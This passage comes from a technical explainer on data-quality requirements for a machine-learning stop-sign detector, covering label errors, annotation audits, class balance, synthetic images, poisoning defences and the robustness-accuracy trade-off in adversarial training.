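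Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, worked with smaller data sets and replaced correct labels instead of adding wrong ones. Their classification tests used three tables of 1,000 to 7,032 records, on bank loans, contraception and telephone customers. They trained five types of model on 80% of each table, changed labels at random in steps of 10%, and averaged five runs. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

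F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With up to 20% of the training labels wrong, most models lost no more than 10% in F1 score. Once the share of correct labels fell to one divided by the number of classes, the models did worse than guessing in proportion to the class sizes. With two classes, that share is 50%, at which the sample-size relation also predicts that the labels contain no information. The results of two model types, a small neural network and a support vector machine, varied considerably between runs on some of the data, so a single training run would be a poor guide to their sensitivity to label errors.

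Budach and colleagues also degraded five other properties of the data, including completeness and uniqueness. For classification, exact duplicates had little effect except on the smallest table. Missing values in the training data usually reduced performance surprisingly little, but when they appeared only in the test data, performance fell faster and ended below that of a model that always chooses the most common class. Accuracy is one of several data properties that affect performance, and its importance depends partly on whether the training and test data have the same faults.

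Unlike these two studies, *Prompt learning with bounding box constraints for medical image segmentation* (2025) randomly displaced the edges of the training boxes, for a model that outlines organs after training on only 20 samples. The researchers measured the displacement as a percentage of the image's pixels and scored the results by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct regions divided by the sum of their areas. Displacements below 1.5% lowered the score by about half a point on two of the three data sets and by 2.5 points on the third, which shows spleens. Displacements of 3–5% lowered the scores from 92.3 to 85.0, from 89.8 to 68.5 and, for the spleens, from 82.8 to 58.0.

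The number of correct examples explains much of why one network tolerated 100 random labels for every correct one, while another lost 25 points because its boxes were slightly off. Rolnick and colleagues never removed correct examples, and they found that losing them does more harm than gaining wrong ones. The bank-loan table had 800 records left for training. By the sample-size relation, that many records with 20% random flips contain about as much information as 290 clean ones. With 20 medical samples, even random errors are unlikely to average out.

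The effect of label errors also depends on the task. Thousands of correct labels for a digit can outweigh a wrong one, but a displaced bounding box changes the location that the model has to learn. Rolnick and colleagues also chose the best learning rate for each noise level, and a developer who does not know the noise level may fail to do this. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) warns that networks can also overfit wrong labels. This may make them more vulnerable to manipulated inputs.

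The stop-sign detector's training data contains many frames but far fewer different signs. A labeller who overlooks a sign in one frame will probably overlook it in the next, so errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, and the sample-size relation should count signs instead of frames. None of these experiments corrected the labels of a real driving data set and retrained a detector on them. The evidence that accurate training labels improve this detector's performance comes from the statistical argument and from results on other tasks, so the team has to measure how large the effect is.

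### Wrong labels in the test set

Random errors in the test labels make a good model look worse than it is. If a two-class model has accuracy a and each test label is wrong with probability r, the model scores a point when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

A model that is 98% accurate scores 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 95.1% on a test set where 3% of the labels are randomly flipped. A perfect model would score 97%. If the developer knows the fraction of labels flipped, r, they can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − r)/(1 − 2r).

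Wrong test labels lower measured accuracy by r(2a − 1), where r is the share of wrong labels and a is the model's true accuracy, so the loss is larger for better models. With 20% wrong labels, a 75% accurate model loses 10 percentage points and a 98% accurate one loses 19. Budach and colleagues found that 20% wrong test labels understated performance by up to about 10%. The loss could be larger for a safety component, which should be much more accurate than a model predicting which customers will cancel a telephone contract. Understated performance may lead the team to reject a satisfactory model, which wastes effort, but it does not make an unsafe model look safe.

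Systematic errors are more dangerous in a test, because a model can learn to repeat them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten standard test sets of images, text and sound. Software flagged labels that disagreed with a model's predictions, and five paid workers judged each flagged example they received. If fewer than three agreed with the original label, the label counted as an error. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged cases. The estimated average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for a large collection of sketches. ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, had nearly 6%.

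Correcting these errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The ranking changed drastically only when the models were compared solely on images whose original label was wrong and had a clear correction. On those images, correcting the labels moved NASNet, a large network, from 1st to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled images from the test set to raise the share of originally mislabelled ones. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when this share reached 9%, up from 2.9% in the full test set.

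They suggest that larger models are better at reproducing labellers' systematic mistakes, though they leave the cause open. Part of the reversal may come from how they selected the images, because any model that agrees with the original label on this subset is wrong by definition. ResNet-50, which also supplied the predictions used to flag errors and propose corrections, rose from 20th to 2nd. Still, if a team compared forty candidate detectors on images with more label errors than these benchmarks, it might choose the one that best imitates its labellers' mistakes.

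### When the detector and the labels miss the same signs

Omitting the same kind of label from both training and test data can hide a failure to meet SR1, the requirement to find stop signs in 95% of frames. Suppose the test recordings contain 10,000 appearances of stop signs, and annotators label 9,600 but omit 400, perhaps because those signs are small or partly hidden. The detector has learned from similar omissions in the training data to ignore such signs, so it misses all 400. It also misses 2% of the labelled appearances, or 192. Its measured detection rate is therefore 98%, although it finds only about 94% of all appearances.

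The test compares 9,408 detections with 9,600 labels, which gives a recall of 98%. True recall is 9,408 out of 10,000, or 94.1%, which is below the level SR1 requires. A larger test set with the same proportion of missing labels would give the same wrong figure with greater statistical confidence.

The example assumes the worst about the omitted signs. In general, if annotators omit a share q of the signs, and the detector finds a share m of the labelled signs and a share h of the omitted ones,

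true recall = (1 − q)m + qh

If the detector found none of the omitted signs (h = 0), its true recall would be 94.1%. If it found half of them, its true recall would be 96.1% and it would pass, but the test would count those 200 correct detections as false. A detector that found all 400 would appear to have a precision of only 96%, even if every sign it reported was real. A developer who tuned it to reduce these "false" detections would make it worse.

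Budach and colleagues observed an extreme version of this effect when they corrupted training and test labels together. Scores first fell, then began to rise again once the share of wrong labels passed a certain level (one half for two classes), because the models had learned wrong answers that matched the corrupted test labels.

An omission rate of 4% is realistic. When experts checked a sample of images, Penquitt and colleagues found that the original labels missed 11% of the visible objects in Cityscapes, 13% in COCO, 19% in Pascal VOC and 42% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the dataset's makers had marked as "don't care". Missing objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class most annotators agreed on amounted to between 2.4% and 7.3% of the number of original labels.

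Penquitt and colleagues then tested six detectors against the old and new labels. On KITTI, RT-DETR's average precision fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while that of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. They attribute the rise to correct detections that the old labels had counted as false. The drop suggests that RT-DETR had learned the original labelling conventions, including ignoring certain regions, so only part of the drop reflects labelling mistakes. Although they describe the rankings as largely stable across the four data sets, Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first on KITTI.

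### Misplaced boxes on distant signs

If a square box w pixels wide shifts sideways by five pixels, its IoU with its original position is (w − 5)/(w + 5), because the two positions share an area of w(w − 5) and together cover w(w + 5). The same shift therefore lowers IoU most for distant signs, which look small. The distances in the table assume a sign 0.75 metres wide and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

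| Width of sign in the image | Distance | IoU after a 5-pixel shift | Sideways error on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 19 m | 0.78 | 0.09 m |
| 20 pixels | 38 m | 0.60 | 0.19 m |
| 10 pixels | 75 m | 0.33 | 0.38 m |

All three signs are within the 80 metres of SR1. If the test requires an IoU of at least 0.5 and the label for the most distant sign is off by five pixels, even a perfectly placed box counts as one missed sign and one false detection. Imprecise labels can therefore make a detector's results for distant signs look poor.

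On the road, the sideways error is only 0.38 metres, well within the 1.2-metre limit in SR3. A box with a good IoU can also give a large position error. Suppose the car estimates distance from a sign's apparent size, and the detector draws a box of 11 by 11 pixels around a sign of 10 by 10. The IoU is 0.83, but the car places the sign at 68 metres instead of 75. The labels therefore need separate checks for overlap and position in metres.

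Random shifts in the training boxes tend to cancel out over many signs, but the error from boxing only the visible part of a sign does not. When a hedge hides half of a sign, a box around the visible half has an IoU of 0.5 with the correct box, whatever the distance to the sign. To prevent this, Paterson and colleagues include a data requirement that every box must contain the entire stop sign, even any hidden part. They train the labellers to do this and check a random sample of the boxes.

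Systematic position errors also occur in professionally produced driving data. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) examined three-dimensional box annotations based on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, and a vehicle travelling at 30 metres a second moves three metres in that time. The annotators had apparently fitted boxes to measurements taken slightly before or after the time on the label. The researchers estimated each vehicle's motion and moved the boxes accordingly. Some original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel, and the error tended to grow with speed.

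To estimate the effect on testing, Justo Miro and colleagues added random position errors of similar size to the test labels of Argoverse 2, one of the data sets. An existing detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than its 2.3-point lead over an earlier competitor. Its average position error rose from 0.46 to 0.65 metres. The researchers had to treat the original labels as correct, and they added random errors, whereas the real ones follow the direction of travel. A detector trained on labels with those real errors could learn to repeat them and still score well. The error estimates come from only ten recordings per data set, and for Argoverse 2 the researchers picked those with the fastest traffic.

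A stop sign does not move, so this error would not affect it. A similar error would arise if the labelling software used the wrong time for the car's own position. At 30 miles an hour, a delay of 50 milliseconds would shift the sign's labelled position by 0.67 metres, more than half the error SR3 allows.

### Deriving a limit and checking it with an audit

Paterson and colleagues say that data accuracy requirements should define acceptable limits, but they give no numerical limit for the stop-sign labels. A team can derive one from the performance requirement and then audit a sample of the labels against it. The procedure for omitted signs is as follows.

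1. Choose the requirement and the labelling error that threatens it most. Here these are the 95% in SR1 and omitted signs in the test set.

2. Calculate the largest tolerable error rate. Setting true recall to at least 0.95 in the formula above gives q ≤ (m − 0.95)/(m − h). For m, use the lower confidence limit of the measured recall, and assume h = 0 until there is evidence for a higher value. If m is 98%, the limit is 3.06%. If m is 96%, it is only 1.04%, so a detector that barely passes needs much better test labels.

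3. Draw the sample at random from all the test images, including those that look unproblematic. Take one frame per physical sign, since neighbouring frames probably share the same errors. The chosen frames should cover the whole range of distances up to 80 metres.

4. Have auditors look for signs without seeing the existing labels. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class, the share who chose it rose by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, although it did not rise in KITTI. A map of known stop signs is a useful second check because auditors overlook signs too. Even the new labels of Penquitt and colleagues still lacked between 4% and 12% of the objects.

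5. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the omission rate and compare it with the limit from step 2. If the auditors find n signs and a share p of them has no label, the upper end of the Wilson interval, which Penquitt and colleagues also used, is

   [p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

With a limit of 3.06%, an audit of 600 signs passes if at most ten lack a label. Ten omissions (1.7% of the sample) give an upper confidence limit of 3.04%, while eleven give 3.25%. A smaller audit can pass only with fewer omissions, and an audit of fewer than 122 signs cannot pass even with none. If the true omission rate is 1%, the audit of 600 signs passes about 96% of the time. If it is 2%, the audit fails about two times in three, and the team would need a larger sample to show that the labels are good enough.

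Omissions are likely to be concentrated among small signs. If only 100 of the 600 audited signs are more than 50 metres away, the overall result is weak evidence about those distant signs. The team should audit distant and half-hidden signs separately, with at least 122 signs in each group to apply the same limit. The team can also run the detector on the omitted signs that the auditors found. The share that the detector finds is an estimate of h, which may justify a less strict limit.

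Other labelling errors need their own limits. If class errors are random, their rate r must be no more than 0.01/0.96, or about 1%, to keep them from understating a 98% accurate model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. For boxes, a minimum IoU of 0.8 between the label and the auditor's box allows a sideways shift of up to one ninth of the sign's width. That is just over four pixels for a sign 40 pixels wide and about one pixel for a sign 10 pixels wide.

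No formula predicts how a particular network will respond to errors in its training set, so the team has to measure the effect by experiment. It can copy the kinds of error found in the audit into a carefully checked part of the training data, at several rates, and train the detector several times at each rate. It then measures recall and position error on the audited test set. The training limit is the highest error rate at which the detector still meets its requirements. This limit may be less strict than the one for the test set, and Northcutt and colleagues recommend prioritizing test labels when money is short.

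If an audit fails, software can help find the labels that need correcting, but it cannot replace the random sample. Penquitt and colleagues compared several automatic methods on real label errors. The best one listed the detections that matched no label, starting with the most confident. At its best setting on Cityscapes, it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were right. Such a list never includes signs that both the annotators and the detector missed, which are the ones that made recall look too high in the example.

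Northcutt and colleagues found the same limitation when experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the software had not flagged. The experts disagreed with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%. More than half of the disputed pictures had two equally valid labels. After correcting the labels and the instructions that led to the errors, the team should audit a new random sample, since the error rate from the old one applies only to the uncorrected labels.

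## Choosing between data requirements that compete

A labeller who spends a week auditing old bounding boxes has less time to draw new ones, and other data requirements compete in similar ways. Paterson and colleagues set five data requirements (DR) for the stop-sign detector and describe how a development team might meet them.

| Requirement | Condition | How the team meets it |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 | All images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | It uses a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
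| DR2 | All road signs in the images are found on UK roads | It reuses images from Germany and removes those with irrelevant signs |
| DR3 | Every box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | It trains the labellers and checks a random sample of boxes |
| DR4 | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | It merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
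| DR5 | The samples represent each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | It finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones |

Four of the five involve a compromise. Using the German images, for example, spares the team a recording campaign. But even after the team deletes those with German-only signs, the rest still show roads where people drive on the right and most signs stand on that side, so a detector trained on them may learn to expect signs there. The method's handbook, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), allows such substitutes if the developers record their decisions in a data generation log and justify every departure from the requirements.

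### Completeness against cost

The six conditions in MLR2 form 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If the team wants 50 images of each, it needs 86,400 images of stop signs, and DR4 requires the same number for every other kind of sign. With 43 kinds of sign, as in an example in the AMLAS guidance, the total is 3.7 million images.

Some of these combinations hardly ever occur. Suppose heavy fog affects 1% of the signs a car passes, severe damage affects 1%, and 50% obscuration affects 5%. If the three are independent, all three occur together at one sign in 200,000, and the team would have to pass ten million signs to collect 50 examples.

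DR5 requires only viable combinations, so the team can exclude impossible ones. Ruling out glare in the dark removes 432 combinations and leaves 1,296. But this exclusion would be a mistake if oncoming headlights can dazzle the camera, so someone who knows the roads should review each one.

The team can reduce the number of images much further by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. Each image covers 15 pairs, such as its rain level with its fog level. Collecting 50 images of every pair takes at least 800 images, because rain and fog alone have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, and a well-planned collection needs only slightly more. However, this plan can miss difficulties that arise only when three conditions occur together. Paterson and colleagues mention fog, an obscured sign and low light as a particularly challenging combination, and the team can add a separate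 requirement for each such combination it knows about.

A data set can also lack a combination of a condition and a class, and measured accuracy may still be excellent. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) recounts a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers needed chest scans of people without the disease and used a common data set that consisted of scans of children. Their models learned to tell adults from children instead of detecting Covid-19.

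Giunchiglia and colleagues give no accuracy figures, but a simplified example shows how well such a model can score. Suppose the data contain 1,000 scans of adults with Covid-19 and 1,000 of healthy children. The two classes are balanced and both age groups are well represented. A model that only distinguishes adults from children correctly classifies all 2,000 scans, and any test scans from the same two sources. On an adult ward where one patient in ten has Covid-19, it classifies every patient as having the disease and is right 10% of the time. Including healthy adults in the test data would have exposed the error.

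The team should count its images for each combination of class and condition. If every picture of heavy fog contains a stop sign, the detector may learn to report one in any heavy fog.

The team has collected too few images if recall drops sharply in the combinations that have few, and too many of a combination if developers can leave half of its images out of training without lowering recall there.

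### Filling gaps with synthetic images

Developers can make synthetic images by altering real ones, such as by drawing rain over a dry scene, or by rendering whole scenes in a simulator. Rare combinations of conditions then take no more effort to produce than common ones, and nobody has to drive in dangerous weather. Labeling also takes little work. Adding rain does not move the objects in an image, so their original bounding boxes still fit, and a simulator records where it places each object.

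The AMLAS guidance describes a training set in which simulated samples show hazardous situations more often than real samples do, and warns that a model may fit the simulator's image artefacts. If the team adds synthetic rain only to pictures of stop signs, the artefacts become a clue to the class, as age was in the chest scans. The team should add the same rain to pictures of other signs and of roads without signs.

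The guidance requires developers to identify how a simulation differs from reality and to show that the differences do not matter for safety. They also record the simulator's settings so that others can repeat the process, and the simulator may need separate approval. For altered medical images, the guidance suggests that a clinician review a random sample to check that they remain credible. This review is useful but not sufficient, because a network can respond to pixel patterns that people do not notice. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to show that synthetic data suit the real environment rather than the peculiarities of one simulator.

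A team can at least measure whether its synthetic rain helps:

1. Set aside some real images of heavy rain and never train on them.
2. Add synthetic heavy rain to dry images of similar signs, and run an existing detector on both groups. If it misses 20% of the signs in real rain but only 5% in synthetic rain, the synthetic rain is too easy.
3. Train the detector with and without the synthetic images, and compare the results on the real ones.

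The third step is decisive, but its precision is limited by how few real images the team has. With 100 real images, a recall of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so the comparison can reveal only a large benefit. If successive versions of the detector score higher on synthetic rain but not on real rain, the team has relied too much on the simulator.

### Balance against relevance

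DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign, but some signs are much more common than others on the road, and most of what a camera records is not a sign. Balanced data help in training because a model trained on very few stop signs can achieve a low loss by ignoring them. But the model also learns from the data how common stop signs are, and balanced data give it the wrong frequency.

Suppose half the image patches in the training set contain a stop sign, and the detector gives a new patch a score of 0.90. On the road, only 1% of the patches it examines contain one. (This share is called the prevalence.) The score can be converted with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

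- The score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 0.90/0.10, or 9 to 1.
- At 50% prevalence the odds before looking at the patch were 1 to 1, so its appearance multiplied them by 9.
- On the road, the odds before looking are 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 99.
- Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, which is a probability of 9/108, or about 8%.

In general,

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds on the road / odds in the training set)

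A patch on the road would need an original score of 0.9989 to have a 90% probability of containing a stop sign. The correction assumes that the scores were right for the balanced data and that stop signs look the same there as on the road. It also requires the right prevalence. In a town where 3% of patches contain a stop sign, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of 22%, so one correction for all roads may be too strict in some places and too lenient in others.

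Balanced test data distort precision but not recall. A detector that finds 95% of stop signs and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other patches has a precision of 95% when half the patches contain a sign, but 16% when one in a hundred does. Its recall is 95% in both cases. A balanced test set can therefore support a claim about SR1, but evidence for the precision part of MLR1 has to come from a realistic mix of images or from a calculation like this one.

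When the team discards surplus speed-limit signs to satisfy DR4, the detector has fewer examples to learn them from, and recalculating the odds does not restore the lost data. The team can instead keep all the images and give errors on rare classes more weight in the loss function, but Ashmore and colleagues note that such weights can be ineffective for deep networks that train for many rounds. Merging the wildlife warnings does little harm as long as the car responds to all of them in the same way. The AMLAS guidance also allows classes of unequal size if the developers justify them.

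Equal class sizes can hide an imbalance in other features. The guidance cites a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Including equal numbers of patients with and without kidney failure would not have corrected that imbalance.

To check whether balancing has distorted the scores, the team can run the detector on ordinary recordings and look at every detection that scored about 0.90. If only one in twelve is a real stop sign, the team has not corrected the scores for prevalence. If the team instead trains on signs at their natural frequencies, the detector will tend to mistake rare signs for common ones.

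### Quantity against label accuracy

With a fixed budget, a team can label many images once or fewer images several times. Suppose it can afford N labels on whether a patch contains a stop sign, and each annotator is wrong 5% of the time at random. It can label N patches once, or give N/3 patches to three annotators each and take the majority answer. A majority is wrong if two or all three are wrong:

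3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

Random errors at rate r multiply the value of a training label by (1 − 2r)², so the N single labels are worth about 0.81N correct ones, and the N/3 majority labels are worth 0.9855² × N/3, or about 0.32N. Single labels are clearly better for training. The table compares the two plans for a budget of 3,000 labels and also shows the results of using the labels to test a detector whose true accuracy is 98%.

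| | One label per patch | Three labels per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 0.7% |
| Value for training, in correct labels | 2,430 | 971 |
| Measured accuracy of the detector | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| Apparent mistakes by the detector | 204 | 27 |
| of which the label is wrong | 147 | 7 |

The smaller set is better for testing. Both sets give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, but the single labels in the larger set understate accuracy by almost five points, and adding more of them would not correct this. An engineer who used the larger set to investigate the detector's failures would also waste most of the time on labelling mistakes.

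This comparison assumes that there are two classes, errors are equally likely in both directions, each feature predicts the label only weakly, annotators err independently, and images cost nothing. The last assumption is wrong for rare conditions. If obtaining an image costs more than about nine times as much as labelling it once, labelling each image three times is better even for training. So the team might label ordinary daylight scenes once but fog scenes three times, because it had to wait until winter to collect them.

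Under the same assumptions, voting is never the better choice for training when images are free, however careless the annotators are, but experiments suggest that this is too simple. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) added controlled label noise to the handwritten digits of MNIST and let a model either obtain new examples or have old ones labelled again. As the noise increased, repeating labels became more important relative to new examples. One possible reason is that a network can overfit wrong labels, which the calculation ignores. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) derives a threshold of annotator quality above which labelling many examples once is better. Its method estimates each annotator's reliability from disagreements with the model. At an error rate of 5%, these results give little reason to prefer voting for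 training data.

Voting also wastes information, since a unanimous vote and a two-to-one vote produce the same label. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves that, for a simple statistical model, training on every annotator's label is more efficient than training on the majority label, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of annotators. A team that has paid for three labels per example should therefore keep all three.

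The number of labels can also vary from image to image. The method in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) requests more labels for an image only until its confidence in the answer is high enough. In simulations with ten labellers and a budget of 15,000 labels, it needed 2.75 labels per image, while the next most efficient method needed 4.78. With less reliable labellers, the advantage shrank to 4.07 labels against 5.

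The assumption most likely to fail for road scenes is that annotators make mistakes independently. If a branch hides most of a sign, all three may miss it. If two of the five percentage points of error come from such shared mistakes, the majority is wrong 2.3% of the time instead of 0.7%, and adding annotators cannot bring the rate below 2%. Discussion may correct some errors that voting does not. The AMLAS guidance cites a study of eye disease in which three specialists voted on each label and then adjudicated their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the adjudicated labels than against the majority vote.

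Individual habits matter even more for subjective judgements. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines ratings of toxic and unsafe text, where people disagree for good reasons. When the analysis accounted for each rater's consistent behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one data set and from 9 to 20 on another. These numbers do not apply to labelling patches for stop signs, which is much less a matter of opinion, but three annotators with the same habit are still no better than one.

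If someone checks the images and finds that most of the detector's apparent mistakes in a test are labelling errors, the team has spent too much on adding test labels and too little on making them accurate. For the training set, the team can spend a small sum on new images and the same sum on relabelling old ones. If relabelling improves recall more, the team should have checked more labels.

### Security against completeness

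An attacker who poisons the training data usually has to add images that differ from the rest. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, describes how developers exploit this by removing outliers before training, a step called sanitisation. To find backdoors, developers often compare images by the features a network computes from them, because a trigger such as a small sticker hardly changes the image as a whole.

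Removing outliers to eliminate poisoned data can also remove examples of rare hazards. For example, a training set of 100,000 images might contain 100 poisoned images and 200 images of damaged signs in heavy fog. Suppose a filter removes the 1,000 most unusual images, including 90 of the poisoned ones. If the foggy images look equally unusual, the filter also removes 180 of them. The training set then loses 1% of its images but 90% of its examples of that hazard, and the average score may hardly change.

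Experiments on other kinds of data support the concern. In the Amulet tests, removing 10% of the training examples as outliers lowered accuracy on small photographs by nine percentage points. Duddu and colleagues cite research in which outlier detection flagged members of minority groups too often, and flagged more of them as the training set grew. Collecting more data therefore does not reliably solve the problem. They also point out that rare classes can make poisoned samples harder to notice, so a team cannot safely exempt all rare images from checks.

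Papers on such defences acknowledge the problem more often than they measure it. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) presents a method that looks for examples whose loss changes unusually during training, and warns that it may mark minority classes as anomalous because a model's progress on so few examples is unstable. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) calculates an approximate limit on the damage an attacker can do after outlier removal, assuming that the removal does not significantly change the distribution of clean data. Losing most of the fog images might violate that assumption. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) criticises earlier theoretical work for not discussing how much such a defence reduces accuracy on clean data.

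Sanitisation may also fail to provide the security that the team chose it for. In an experiment with handwritten ones and sevens in *Certified Defenses*, poisoned samples equal to 30% of the data corrupted the outlier detector and raised the test error to 40%. With a detector that the attacker could not influence, the limit on test error was 7%.

None of these works tested rare driving conditions, so the team has to run its own experiment. It labels every image with its weather, lighting and damage, applies the filter, and compares the share of images removed in each condition. It then trains one detector on the full set and another on the filtered set, and measures both detectors' recall in the rare conditions. It repeats both runs with a trial backdoor in the data to find out how much protection the filter provides.

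The conflict is much milder if the filter only flags images for a person to inspect. At 30 seconds per image, one person can check 1,000 images in a little over eight hours. Reviewers will notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, but not a trigger too faint to see. The team can also filter images from outside sources more strictly than recordings from its own cars, if it has kept those recordings secure since the drive.

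The first sign that the filter is too strict is that it removes a far higher share of the data from fog or heavy rain than it does on average. A fall in recall under those conditions confirms it. If the trial backdoor still works after filtering, the filter is too weak or selects on the wrong features.

### Why verification data follow different rules

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Developers train and adjust the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. When they consider a model ready for release, the verification team tests it on verification data that the developers have never seen. Paterson and colleagues require the verification data to be accurate and relevant, but they don't require it to be balanced or complete.

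The development and verification sets differ because they serve different purposes. The detector has to learn the whole range of conditions from the development data. The verification team looks for realistic ways to make it fail, so it concentrates on difficult cases. According to the AMLAS guidance, several difficulties seldom occur together in recordings of normal driving. For example, a development set will probably not contain a car approaching on the wrong side of an icy road in rain and fog, but the verification team can include that scene deliberately.

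Relevance still matters because a failure on an impossible image is not evidence against the detector. If the team synthesizes a difficult scene, it has to justify why that scene could occur. Accuracy matters because developers may have to return to an earlier stage after each failure, and that work would be unnecessary if the failure came from a wrong label.

A score on such a set does not estimate performance on the road. Suppose half the verification images show heavy fog, where the detector finds 88% of the signs, and the other half show clear weather, where it finds 99%. The average is 93.5%, apparently too low for SR1. But if only 2% of the signs on the road are in heavy fog, the average weighted by road conditions is 98.8%. Neither average shows whether the detector is robust enough in fog, so the team should report the result for each condition and the weights it used.

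The guidance requires secrecy because a developer who knows which image a model fails on can train the model to get that image right without fixing the general weakness that caused the failure. For critical components, it suggests that separate engineers, or even separate organisations, develop and verify the model. If the detector's score on the verification data improves with every release but its score on newly collected images of the same kind does not, the developers have probably learned too much about the verification set, and the team needs a new one.

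## Accuracy and robustness to disturbed or hostile inputs

Fog, glare and sensor faults disturb the camera's images by accident, but an attacker looks for changes that exploit the detector's weaknesses. An input deliberately altered to make a model fail is called adversarial, and the change is often too small for people to notice. The team can test the detector in fog by collecting foggy images and counting the signs it misses. To test it against adversarial inputs, the team has to search for the most harmful change within a stated size limit, because a random change of the same size rarely causes an error.

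MLR2 covers only natural disturbance and damage, so resistance to manipulated signs is a separate requirement.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss L(x, y; θ) small over the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make the worst loss near each example small:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over changes δ of size at most ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

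Researchers usually measure the size of δ by the largest change to any one pixel value. A limit ε of 8/255 allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that no change within the limit turns a stop sign into something else.

The training software alternates between two steps. It first adjusts the pixels of each image several times to raise the loss, staying within the limit, and then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. With ten pixel adjustments per image, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as training on the original images.

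Robust accuracy is the share of test examples on which the model stays correct under every allowed change to the input. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving the example unchanged is one of the allowed changes. Testers can't try every change, so they run strong attacks and report the share of examples the model still gets right. A better attack may later lower that figure. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that many proposed defences failed against stronger attacks.

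They also found that adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, because the altered images served as extra examples. On the full data sets it lowered ordinary accuracy, and lowered it further when larger alterations were allowed.

### A task in which the two must conflict

To show that this loss may be unavoidable, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1 and equally common. Each example has two kinds of feature:

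- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. For a stop sign, it might be the octagonal outline, which a branch sometimes hides.
- Each of n weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. These might be faint regularities in colour or texture.

Suppose p = 0.95, n = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

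An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature against the label, moving its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift is far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1.

The theorem covers every classifier, regardless of how it combines the features. An input is mixed if its strong feature indicates one class and its weak features come from the other class's distribution. The bound then follows in four steps.

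1. Without an attack, the weak features always come from the correct class, so an input is mixed with probability 1 − p, here 5%. On those inputs, a classifier that follows the strong feature is wrong.
2. Let A be the share of mixed inputs on which the classifier follows the strong feature. This causes an ordinary error of (1 − p)A. If the total ordinary error is e, then A is at most e/(1 − p). With e = 1%, A is at most 20%.
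3. Under attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the wrong class. The strong feature is still right 95% of the time, so 95% of inputs are now mixed. The classifier cannot distinguish them from ordinary mixed inputs and again follows the strong feature at most 20% of the time. It is therefore right on at most 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of all inputs.
4. On the other 5%, both kinds of feature indicate the wrong class. A classifier could be right there only by contradicting both, but that would cause errors on the 95% of ordinary inputs where both are right. Errors spent this way buy less robust accuracy than errors spent on mixed inputs, so the ceiling does not rise.

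In general,

robust accuracy ≤ e × p/(1 − p)

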